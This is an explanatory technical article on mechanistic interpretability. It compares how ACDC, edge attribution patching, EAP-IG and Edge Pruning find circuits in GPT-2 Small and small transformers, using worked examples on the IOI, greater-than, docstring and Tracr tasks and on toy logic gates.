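# ACDC, Edge Attribution Patching, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning Compared

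## Circuits, patching and the four test tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts, as well as its outputs, to work out which algorithm it runs. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it involves searching for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that performs one particular task while the rest contributes little. Researchers first found circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on single components.

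Four methods automate the search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests connections one at a time and drops those that matter little. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced these tests with a fast estimate from gradients, called edge attribution patching (EAP). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) refined the estimate with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which instead trains a mask over all the connections together. Comparing the four methods requires a definition of "connection", a way to switch connections off, a few measures, and some tasks for which people already have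 a good idea of the circuit.

### From a transformer to a graph

A transformer language model takes text as input, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the usual test model in this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

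These components do not form a simple chain. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each later one takes that total as its input. Bhaskar and colleagues write the output of component i as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedding of the input tokens and f_i is whatever the component computes. Since the input is a plain sum, a researcher can take it apart again. The term y_j inside the input of component i is the edge from j to i. A head in layer 2 therefore has edges to components in layers 3 to 11 alike, and the model as a whole becomes a directed graph with components as its nodes.

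An attention head uses its input to form queries and keys, which together determine the positions it attends to, and values, which it copies from those positions. Conmy and colleagues give each head a separate input for each of the three, so that an edge can influence where a head attends without influencing what it copies. This choice accounts for most of the graph's edges. Counting layers from 0, the heads of layer l can read 13l + 1 earlier outputs: the embedding, plus twelve heads and an MLP from each earlier layer. Twelve heads with three inputs each give 36 × (13l + 1) edges per layer, or 31,320 over the twelve layers. The MLPs, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014, and the final output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923. The difference of 432 is exactly three per head, which fits a graph that also counts the links from each head's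 query, key and value nodes to its output node. With a single input per head, the total would fall from 32,491 to 11,611.

A circuit here is a subset of the edges in the model's full graph. Its sparsity is the share of edges left out, 1 − |C|/|G|, where |C| is the number of edges in the circuit and |G| is the number in the full graph. A circuit of 329 edges in GPT-2 Small has a sparsity of 99%.

### Patching an edge, ablating the rest

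To find out whether an edge matters, researchers run the model on a pair of prompts. The clean prompt calls for a certain answer; the corrupted prompt is nearly the same text but lacks the feature that makes this answer right. Activation patching takes the value an edge had on the corrupted prompt and inserts it into a run on the clean one. Syed and colleagues define the effect of an edge E as

|L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)|,

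where L is some score of the model's output, e_corr is the edge's value on the corrupted prompt, and "do" means that the experimenter forces the edge to take that value. Suppose L is 3.5 on the clean prompt and falls to 2.9 once the patch is in: the effect is 0.6. An edge whose patch leaves L at 3.48 has an effect of 0.02 and is a candidate for removal. The bars around the formula matter, because some components push against the right answer and patching them raises the score. Each measurement takes a forward pass of its own, so an exact survey of GPT-2 Small means more than 32,000 of them for every pair of prompts.

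Patching a node changes a component's output for every component downstream, while patching an edge changes it for only one of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which patches along a chosen route through several components and leaves other routes alone. The manual studies of GPT-2 Small relied on path patching.

Patching one edge measures that edge's effect. To test a whole proposed circuit, researchers replace the values on every edge outside it, which they usually call ablation. There are three common choices of replacement value. Suppose an attention head's output along some direction is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 2.6 on the paired corrupted prompt, and 3.0 on average over many corrupted prompts. Zero ablation replaces the 4.0 with 0, mean ablation with 3.0, and resample ablation (also called interchange or counterfactual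 ablation) with 2.6.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Conmy and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues both prefer resampling, which inserts values that the model really produces on some text. The choice affects what a circuit must contain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts. If every prompt in a set ends where a person's name should follow, both methods preserve that information, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name.

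### Measures of a circuit

The simplest score for a task with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus that of the wrong one. If the logits are 15.0 for "Mary" and 11.5 for "John", the difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times (e^3.5) as probable as "John". The score leaves out every other token, and maximising it can push it too high. When Conmy and colleagues used an early version of ACDC to maximise the logit difference, it swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the hand-found circuit.

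Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's output while everything outside it is ablated. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities P and the circuit's Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "Mary", 0.1 to "John" and 0.1 to everything else, and the circuit assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 with natural logarithms. Identical outputs give 0, the lowest possible divergence, so a circuit that does the task better than the model does not score better for it.

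The other common form is a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)).

Here m is the task score, usually the logit difference, and "empty" means the model with all its edges ablated. A faithfulness of 100% means the circuit matches the full model's score, and 0% means it does no better than the empty circuit. Some studies, including that of Wang and colleagues, leave out the empty-circuit term, and whether this matters depends on the corrupted prompts. If they make "John" the right answer, for example, m(model) might be 3.5 and m(empty) −3.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.75 would then have a faithfulness of 75% with the term and 50% without it. If the corrupted prompts contain unrelated names, m(empty) should be close to zero and the two calculations nearly agree.

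Where people have already found a circuit by hand, a method can also be measured by how well it recovers that circuit. The reference circuit's edges count as positives and all others as negatives. As a method keeps more edges, the share of positives kept (the true-positive rate) and the share of negatives kept (the false-positive rate) both rise. Plotting the first against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the ROC AUC, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect recovery. For example, suppose a method ranks six edges in the order A, X, B, Y, Z, W, and only A and B belong to the reference circuit. The reference edge ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairings of a reference edge with another edge, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. ACDC produces separate circuits at separate thresholds rather than a full ranking, so Conmy and colleagues join the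 resulting points with the most pessimistic curve the points allow.

The measure needs some care because so few of the graph's edges belong to the circuit. Conmy and colleagues' version of the best-known hand-found circuit has 1,041 edges, which leaves 31,882 outside it. A false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent on the plot but means 319 wrong edges. High overlap with the hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit containing 90% of that circuit's components was 0% faithful.

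### The four tasks

In **indirect object identification (IOI)**, GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the names with three unrelated ones: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence no longer determines the answer. The metric is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the incorrect one 99.3% of the time.

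Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of 26 of the 144 attention heads. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect it, then the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. The core of the circuit works in three steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn attention away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name. Previous-token and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Two other groups of heads have since caused problems for automated methods. Negative name movers lower the correct answer's logit, and backup name movers take over only when the regular ones are knocked out. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

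**Greater-than.** The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit continuation above 32 is correct. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the task, also for GPT-2 Small. The nouns come from a pool of 120, and the dataset excludes years such as 1700 that are single tokens. In the corrupted prompt, the start year ends in 01, so almost any end year would be correct. The metric is the probability difference, which is the total probability of the years above the start year minus the total for the rest. For example, totals of 0.90 and 0.08 give a difference of 0.82, close to the 81.7% that Hanna and colleagues measured for the model.

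They too traced paths back from the output. The circuit they describe contains the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads from layers 5 to 9. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. When the rest of the model ran on the corrupted prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When only the circuit received corrupted prompts, the difference dropped to −36.6%.

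The **docstring completion** task uses Python docstrings, which often list a function's arguments in order. A typical prompt opens with `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):`, continues with one docstring line describing `state` and another describing `size`, and ends after a third `:param`, where `shape` should follow. The corrupted version has random argument names in both the definition and the docstring, so the documented names no longer show which argument comes next. The metric is the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The model is a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on natural language and Python code.

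A manual analysis from 2023 found the circuit by randomising different parts of the prompt in turn and patching each head at each position. Two heads in layer 3 copy the answer from the definition to the output. They locate the answer using head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4). At the end of the prompt, head 1.4 picks up the last documented name, `size`. Inside the definition, it works with head 2.0 to pass that name to the position of the next argument, which marks `shape` as the one to copy.

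**Tracr programs.** Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. The comparisons use two programs, xproportion and reverse. At each position, xproportion outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. Reverse reverses a list, turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0. Conmy and colleagues corrupt an input by pairing it with a different one from the same data set. For example, a, x, b, x could be paired with x, a, a, b, whose correct output is 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25. They also randomise the signals that encode position. The metric is the squared distance between the two outputs. The reference circuits have 10 edges for xproportion and 15 for reverse.

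None of the three manual studies handed over a ready list of edges in the graph described above. Conmy and colleagues had to translate. For IOI they connected every member of one group of heads with every member of the next, and added the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had left untouched. For greater-than they started from a longer version of the circuit and kept only some of the edges from early layers, because the full set would have made up more than half of the total. For docstring they rebuilt the edges from a written description, since the original analysts had no software for patching single edges. They then ran each translated circuit on its own, with these results:

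| Task | Edges in the model | Edges in the hand-found circuit | Task score, full model | Task score, circuit alone | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 32,923 | 1,041 | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than | 32,923 | 262 | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The docstring circuit, run on its own, scores a wrong name above the correct one on average, so a method could recover the circuit perfectly and the result would still fail the task.

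### Why templates, and which template

All three natural-language tasks come from templates with slots for names, years or arguments. Clean and corrupted prompts made from the same template have the same grammar and, with single-token fillers, the same length, so the value at each position in one can be replaced with the value at the same position in the other. Wang and colleagues also needed positions to match when they averaged values, so they took means within each template, because the seventh token may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

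A template also narrows down what the model could be doing. In a simpler version of the docstring task, a model could succeed by matching the number of the docstring line to the position of the argument. The designers added arguments to the definition so that this shortcut no longer worked, which left one algorithm to look for. Once a task has a published circuit, later work has a reason to reuse that task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 Small's internal features, uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is an existing literature to compare with.

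The drawback is that a circuit explains behaviour on the template but perhaps not far beyond it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

Studies of IOI have also differed in their prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, and Conmy and colleagues took 50 examples from one of them. Bhaskar and colleagues report results separately for two versions, one with a single template and 50 examples in each of its training, validation and test sets, and one with 30 templates and 36,084 test examples. For greater-than, Hanna and colleagues used one sentence pattern and the 01 corruption, while Bhaskar and colleagues used five patterns, swapped in values from other random examples, and counted only probabilities among the hundred two-digit tokens. Bhaskar and colleagues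 also score circuits on held-out prompts, whereas earlier work scored them on the prompts used to find them. The unmodified GPT-2 Small itself has a logit difference of 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts and 4.11 on Conmy and colleagues'. A KL divergence or an AUC from one paper is therefore not directly comparable with a figure from another, even when the task has the same name, and a ranking of methods is safest when a single study ran them all on the same prompts.

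## How ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning choose edges

All four methods take the graph of a model's edges, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a score of the output, and return a subset of the edges. They differ in how they evaluate a single edge, and above all in what values the other edges carry during that evaluation. Those values matter most when two edges have the same function, as with the regular and backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

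A toy model with two edges is enough to show the problem. A component receives a value a over one edge and a value b over another, and outputs

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The component is a logical OR gate, so it outputs 1 if at least one of a and b is 1. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Removing an edge replaces its 1 with 0. Either edge alone preserves the clean output, which drops to 0 only if both edges are removed.

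### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues modelled ACDC on how people find circuits by hand, starting at the output and asking which inputs matter to each component. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Let the current subgraph H be the full graph G.
2. Sort the components from output to input and take the first.
3. Take one edge into this component and put its corrupted value in place of the clean one. Call the result H_new.
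4. If KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently, so that H_new becomes the current subgraph. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

If τ is 0.01 and the current subgraph has a KL divergence of 0.030 from the full model, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.034, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.055. ACDC always removes an edge if doing so lowers the divergence.

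Because ACDC works backward from the output, it tests a component's outgoing edges before its incoming ones. Once it has removed every outgoing edge, nothing that enters the component can reach the output. Removing the incoming edges then changes the divergence by exactly 0, so ACDC removes them too.

Step 4 compares H_new with the current subgraph, so a hundred removals that each add 0.005 would all pass a threshold of 0.01 but together add 0.5. τ therefore limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase, and it controls the circuit's size only indirectly. To get circuits of several sizes, a researcher reruns the search with several thresholds. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library that includes ACDC, describes a different test, in which the algorithm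 removes an edge if the score stays within a tolerance of the full model's score, and this would limit the total increase.

ACDC can use scores other than the KL divergence, but Conmy and colleagues had trouble with them. One alternative was to keep the subgraph's logit difference close to the model's. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 and the subgraph's has risen to 4.2, ACDC discards a head that contributes 0.5 to the right answer, because removing it brings the subgraph's difference down to 3.7, which is closer to the model's. If the subgraph's difference had been 3.3, ACDC would have kept the same head. They also tried removing any edge that changed the score by less than τ in either direction, which did even worse on IOI. The KL divergence was the least flawed option they tried, though with it ACDC found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

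The toy model has no probabilities, so we use the change in y in place of the change in divergence, with τ between 0 and 1. ACDC tests a first. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is still 1, so ACDC removes the edge from a. It then tests b. Because a stays at 0, setting b to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept the edge from a instead.

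The order of testing can also affect the size of the circuit. Suppose preserving the output requires either edge c or both edges a and b. If ACDC tests c first, it removes c and must then keep both a and b. If it tests a first, it removes a and b and keeps only c. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but the first is twice as large. By default, Conmy and colleagues test a component's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. For induction, the task of continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text, they got better results by testing the heads within a layer in ascending order, but they give no general rule for choosing an order.

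### EAP

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. EAP estimates all the effects together from a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope of a curve at one point into a straight line. Syed and colleagues write the score of the output with edge E corrupted as

L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) ≈ L(x_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean.

The last term is the edge's attribution score. It is the dot product of the change in the activation and the gradient of L at the clean run. If an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, patching changes the activation by (−1.5, 0.5). With a gradient of (0.4, −0.2), the score is −1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.7, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower L by 0.7.

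A single backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge because a component's input is a plain sum. If the input of component v is the sum of many earlier outputs, nudging any one of them by a small amount has the same effect as nudging the sum. The gradient is therefore the same for all edges into v, and the score of the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L,

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts and ∇_v L is the gradient at the input of v. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the clean one give everything the formula needs. Syed and colleagues average the scores over a set of prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. Since the scores form a complete ranking, a researcher can read off a circuit of any size without running the method again.

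EAP's estimate fails where the gradient is zero, so EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that works best for ACDC. The KL divergence between the model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so its gradient at the clean run is also 0, and EAP would give all of GPT-2 Small's edges the same score. Syed and colleagues therefore use each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI.

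The toy model has the same problem with an ordinary score. The slope of y with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 at the clean run, where b = 1. By symmetry, the slope with respect to b is also 0. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of 0 and ranks them below any edge with even a small measurable effect.

Patching a alone leaves y at 1, so its exact effect is 0, which is also EAP's estimate. A better approximation of activation patching would not help here, because neither calculation measures the effect of changing both edges together. In some other cases, the linear estimate is inaccurate. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimated and exact effects on the docstring task.

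### EAP-IG

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* replaces the single slope with an average of slopes taken at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The technique, integrated gradients, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who used it to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's prediction. The score of an edge becomes

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m,

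where x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and m is the number of steps. With m = 5, the model runs on blends that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. At the second step, the position that holds "John" in one prompt and "Charlie" in the other receives 40% of the first embedding and 60% of the second. No word has this embedding, but the model can process it like any other vector. With m = 1, the only point is the clean input itself, and EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

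The blended inputs also make the KL divergence usable again. On a blended input, the model's output differs from its output on the clean prompt, so the gradient is generally not zero. Only the last of the five steps, the clean run, contributes nothing.

Suppose that in the toy model a = b = t when the blended input is a fraction t clean. The slope with respect to a is then 1 − t. At t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4, so EAP-IG gives each edge a score of 0.4 in absolute value. With m steps the score is (m − 1)/(2m), which is 0 for one step, 0.25 for two, 0.49 for fifty, and 0.5 in the limit. The two limiting scores add up to 1, the full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. Integrated gradients always divides the whole change among the inputs, a property known as completeness.

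EAP-IG finds both edges, but it no longer estimates what EAP tries to estimate, which is the effect of patching one edge alone. That effect is exactly 0 for either edge, so a score of 0.5 is wrong as an estimate of it. EAP-IG's score is closer to an edge's share of the effect of corrupting everything together. This may be the better quantity for choosing a circuit, since testing a circuit also means corrupting thousands of edges together.

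Five steps is fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares step counts from 2 to 50 on IOI, greater-than and a gender-bias task. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on greater-than, but every larger number tested gave similar, high faithfulness on all three tasks, so five leaves some margin. The paper offers two possible reasons why so few steps are enough. Choosing the right edges may not require an accurate integral, and a clean prompt is probably much closer to its corrupted version than a photograph is to the all-black image often used as the starting point in computer vision.

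Several variants blend something other than the input embeddings. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) blend the outputs of components. They have to do this for one layer's attention heads or one MLP at a time, which makes the method slower in deeper models. It also changes the scores. If a and b in the toy model come from heads in the same layer, they move together and the scores again approach 0.5. If they come from different layers, a moves while b stays at 1, so the slope 1 − b stays at 0 and both edges score 0. The software of Miller and colleagues blends the outputs of all components at once, which is faster but mixes up effects that depend on one another.

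The simplest alternative averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs, with no intermediate points. In the toy model these gradients are 0 and 1, so each edge scores exactly 0.5. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tests all of these methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Blending inputs worked about as well as the slower layer-by-layer method and beat the all-at-once version on every task except IOI. It beat the two-endpoint average only on subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"). Much of the gain over EAP therefore seems to come from taking a gradient somewhere other than the clean run, and little from following the path between the two inputs.

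Later work has also changed the path. EAP-GP starts at the clean embedding and chooses each step by gradient descent, moving towards inputs whose outputs resemble that of the corrupted input. Seth and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps. Their July 2026 library contains thirteen discovery methods, including EAP and ACDC but not Edge Pruning, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default. The library's version of EAP-IG blends the input of the receiving component, while the original blends the prompt's embeddings, so two studies that report results for "EAP-IG" may have calculated different things.

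### From scores to a connected circuit

A list of high-scoring edges need not form a path through the model. Suppose the embedding feeds two heads, A and B, and both feed the output, with these scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Embedding → A | 0.9 |
| Embedding → B | 0.6 |
| B → output | 0.5 |
| A → output | 0.2 |

The top two edges run from the embedding to heads A and B. A circuit with only these edges connects neither head to the output, so it does nothing.

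*Have Faith in Faithfulness* avoids this with a greedy search. The circuit starts with only the output. Each step adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into components already in the circuit, along with the component at its other end. In the example, the search first chooses B → output from the two edges into the output, then adds embedding → B. This gives a working path with the same number of edges.

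Every component this search keeps has an outgoing edge, but some may have no incoming edge. Those components receive only corrupted values, so they are effectively absent from the circuit. A final clean-up removes them, then repeatedly removes any others that become useless as a result. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and the clean-up removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

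Both the top-k rule and the greedy search use absolute scores, so they keep IOI's negative name movers, which work against the right answer. Ranking edges by signed score would leave these components out and produce a circuit that does the task better than the model does. Including them lowers the circuit's task performance but makes it more faithful to the model.

### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning turns the choice into an optimisation problem. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give each edge from j to i a mask z_ji between 0 and 1. The output of component i becomes

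y_i = f_i( Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j ] ),

where y_j is the output of component j in the current run and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, a mask of 0 ablates it, and a mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the current value and 30% of the corrupted one. As the output now varies smoothly with the masks, gradient descent can adjust all of them together.

In an ordinary transformer, all components at a given depth receive the same sum of earlier outputs. Edge Pruning gives each component its own mixture of those outputs, so the program has to store every earlier output separately and compute each component's input individually. This takes more memory than pruning whole components.

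Training aims at two things: a low KL divergence from the full model and a high sparsity. Counting the remaining edges gives no gradient, because the count jumps whenever a mask reaches 0. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore draw each mask at random from a hard concrete distribution, a device from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) for making such counts trainable. For each edge, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

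s = σ( (2/3) log(u/(1 − u)) + log α ), z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts log α. The second formula stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so the mask z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. When log α is 0, z is exactly 0 in about 2.7% of draws, exactly 1 in another 2.7%, and usually somewhere in between. When log α is 3, z is exactly 1 in about 71% of draws. Training can thus gradually make an edge almost always present or almost always absent.

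A Lagrangian term enforces the sparsity. If s now stands for the current sparsity and t for the target, the term is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the total loss while gradient ascent raises λ₁ and λ₂, so the penalty for missing the target sparsity t keeps growing as long as the circuit has too many edges. In the GPT-2 Small experiments, t rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Runs tend to settle a little below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set the final value as high as 1.1 to obtain very sparse circuits, even though actual sparsity cannot exceed 1.

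Training with edge masks alone had difficulty reaching high sparsities, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component a mask and multiplied it by the mask of each of the component's outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges if later heads read their queries, keys and values separately. Setting the head's mask to zero removes all of these edges at once, without each edge mask having to reach zero.

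The final step rounds every mask to 0 or 1. The program averages the mask values to get the share of masks to keep, then looks for a threshold that keeps that share. For example, masks with values of 0.95, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 average 0.5, so the program keeps two of the four, using any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6. In practice, most thresholds fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants a circuit of an exact size can adjust the threshold.

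On the clean input of the toy model, the masked values are a = z_a and b = z_b, so the output falls short of 1 by (1 − z_a)(1 − z_b). Suppose the sparsity target leaves room for one edge, so that z_a + z_b = 1. The shortfall is then z_a(1 − z_a). It is largest, at 0.25, when the two masks are equal, drops to 0.24 when they are 0.6 and 0.4, and shrinks to 0 as either mask approaches 1. An even split is therefore unstable. Once the random draws make one mask slightly larger, training pushes that mask toward 1 and the other toward 0, so a different random seed can produce the other circuit.

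Bhaskar and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small when they ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds on IOI, greater-than and a pronoun task. The circuits for each task had almost the same sparsity and KL divergence, but their edges differed. For most pairs of circuits, between 50% and 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both, which means that two circuits of equal size share between two-thirds and about four-fifths of their edges. A single run therefore gives good evidence that a circuit of a certain size is sufficient, but weaker evidence that any particular edge in it is necessary.

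### Subnetwork probing and HISP

The comparisons include two older pruning methods as baselines, which Conmy and colleagues adapted to circuit discovery. Both methods choose components instead of edges.

Subnetwork probing, from Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), is a forerunner of Edge Pruning. It learns a mask over attention heads and MLPs with an objective that rewards accuracy and sparsity. The original method also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that extracts linguistic information from the model's hidden states. Conmy and colleagues dropped the probe, used the KL divergence as the training objective, and let each mask blend a clean activation with a corrupted one, rather than with zero as in the original. They varied the weight on sparsity from 0.01 to 250 to obtain circuits of different sizes.

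The head importance score for pruning (HISP), from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), is a close relative of EAP. In the adapted version, the importance of a component C is

I_C = (1/n) Σ |(C(x_i) − C(x_i′))ᵀ ∂F/∂C(x_i)|, summed over n prompt pairs,

where F is the task score. Conmy and colleagues normalise the scores within each layer and keep the k highest. Apart from the absolute value, the formula is attribution patching applied to whole components.

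For both baselines, the circuit includes every edge between the remaining components. Ten components in ten different layers, each with a single input, therefore add 45 edges, whether or not the components use them. A component's score can also hide the effects of its individual edges. The gradient at an MLP's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds into, so on a single prompt the MLP's signed score is the sum of the EAP scores of its outgoing edges. If one edge has a score of 0.5 and another −0.5, they cancel in the MLP's HISP score, but EAP ranks both edges highly.

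### Redundant edges and the limits of each choice

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and the two baselines on an OR gate in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, using zero ablation. ACDC kept one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing also kept one, along with several irrelevant components, and HISP kept neither. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to AND gates, which need all their inputs, and ADDER gates, which sum them. They conclude that when corrupted values are patched into a clean run, as in all the methods here, greedy search (ACDC) and learned masks (Edge Pruning) fully recover AND and ADDER gates but only partly recover OR gates, while linear estimates (EAP) miss OR gates altogether. Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly.

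The table extends the toy model to all three gates. It gives the absolute score of one edge when every clean value is 1 and every corrupted value is 0. The reverse column shows the effect of putting one clean value into a corrupted run.

| Gate | Output | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps | EAP-IG, limit | Exact patching in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
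| AND | ab | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ADDER | (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

EAP-IG detects the edges of every gate, but in the limit it gives all of them the same score, so it cannot show whether the model needs both edges or either one is enough. Patching in both directions can show this. Chen and colleagues propose running a discovery method once in each direction and comparing the results. Edges that appear only in the usual direction belong to AND gates, those that appear only in reverse belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. They report that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for the same function, and that AND gates often join paths for different functions that the task requires together.

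Whether missing half of an OR gate counts as an error depends on the purpose of the circuit. One edge is enough for faithfulness, because the toy model's output stays at 1, and omitting the other makes the circuit sparser. But Chen and colleagues also ask for completeness, which here, unlike in integrated gradients, means that the model should no longer be able to do the task once the circuit is removed. A circuit that contains only a fails this test, since b keeps the output at 1. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs both edges, and a perfectly faithful circuit from ACDC or Edge Pruning may contain only one.

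EAP and EAP-IG have a different weakness when the circuit can include only a limited number of edges. Suppose the toy model has a third edge, c, making the output 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.3c, where c is also 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The full output is 1.3, and the best two-edge circuit, c with either a or b, preserves all of it. EAP-IG with five steps scores a, b and c at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so a top-two selection takes a and b, and the output drops to 1. Each score is reasonable on its own, but the method assumes that edges are independent, so it cannot lower the score of b once a is in the circuit. EAP ranks c first but scores both a and b at 0, and in a full-sized model thousands of other edges would rank above them.

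ACDC solves this case with any threshold below 0.3. Bhaskar and colleagues criticise it for failing to capture interactions between edges, which is only partly fair. ACDC measures each edge after making the earlier removals, so it detects that b matters once a is gone. But it never revisits a decision, so each result depends on the order of the earlier tests. Edge Pruning adjusts all the masks jointly and can reverse earlier changes until the final rounding. However, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best circuit, and the disagreement between seeds shows that many circuits are nearly equally good.

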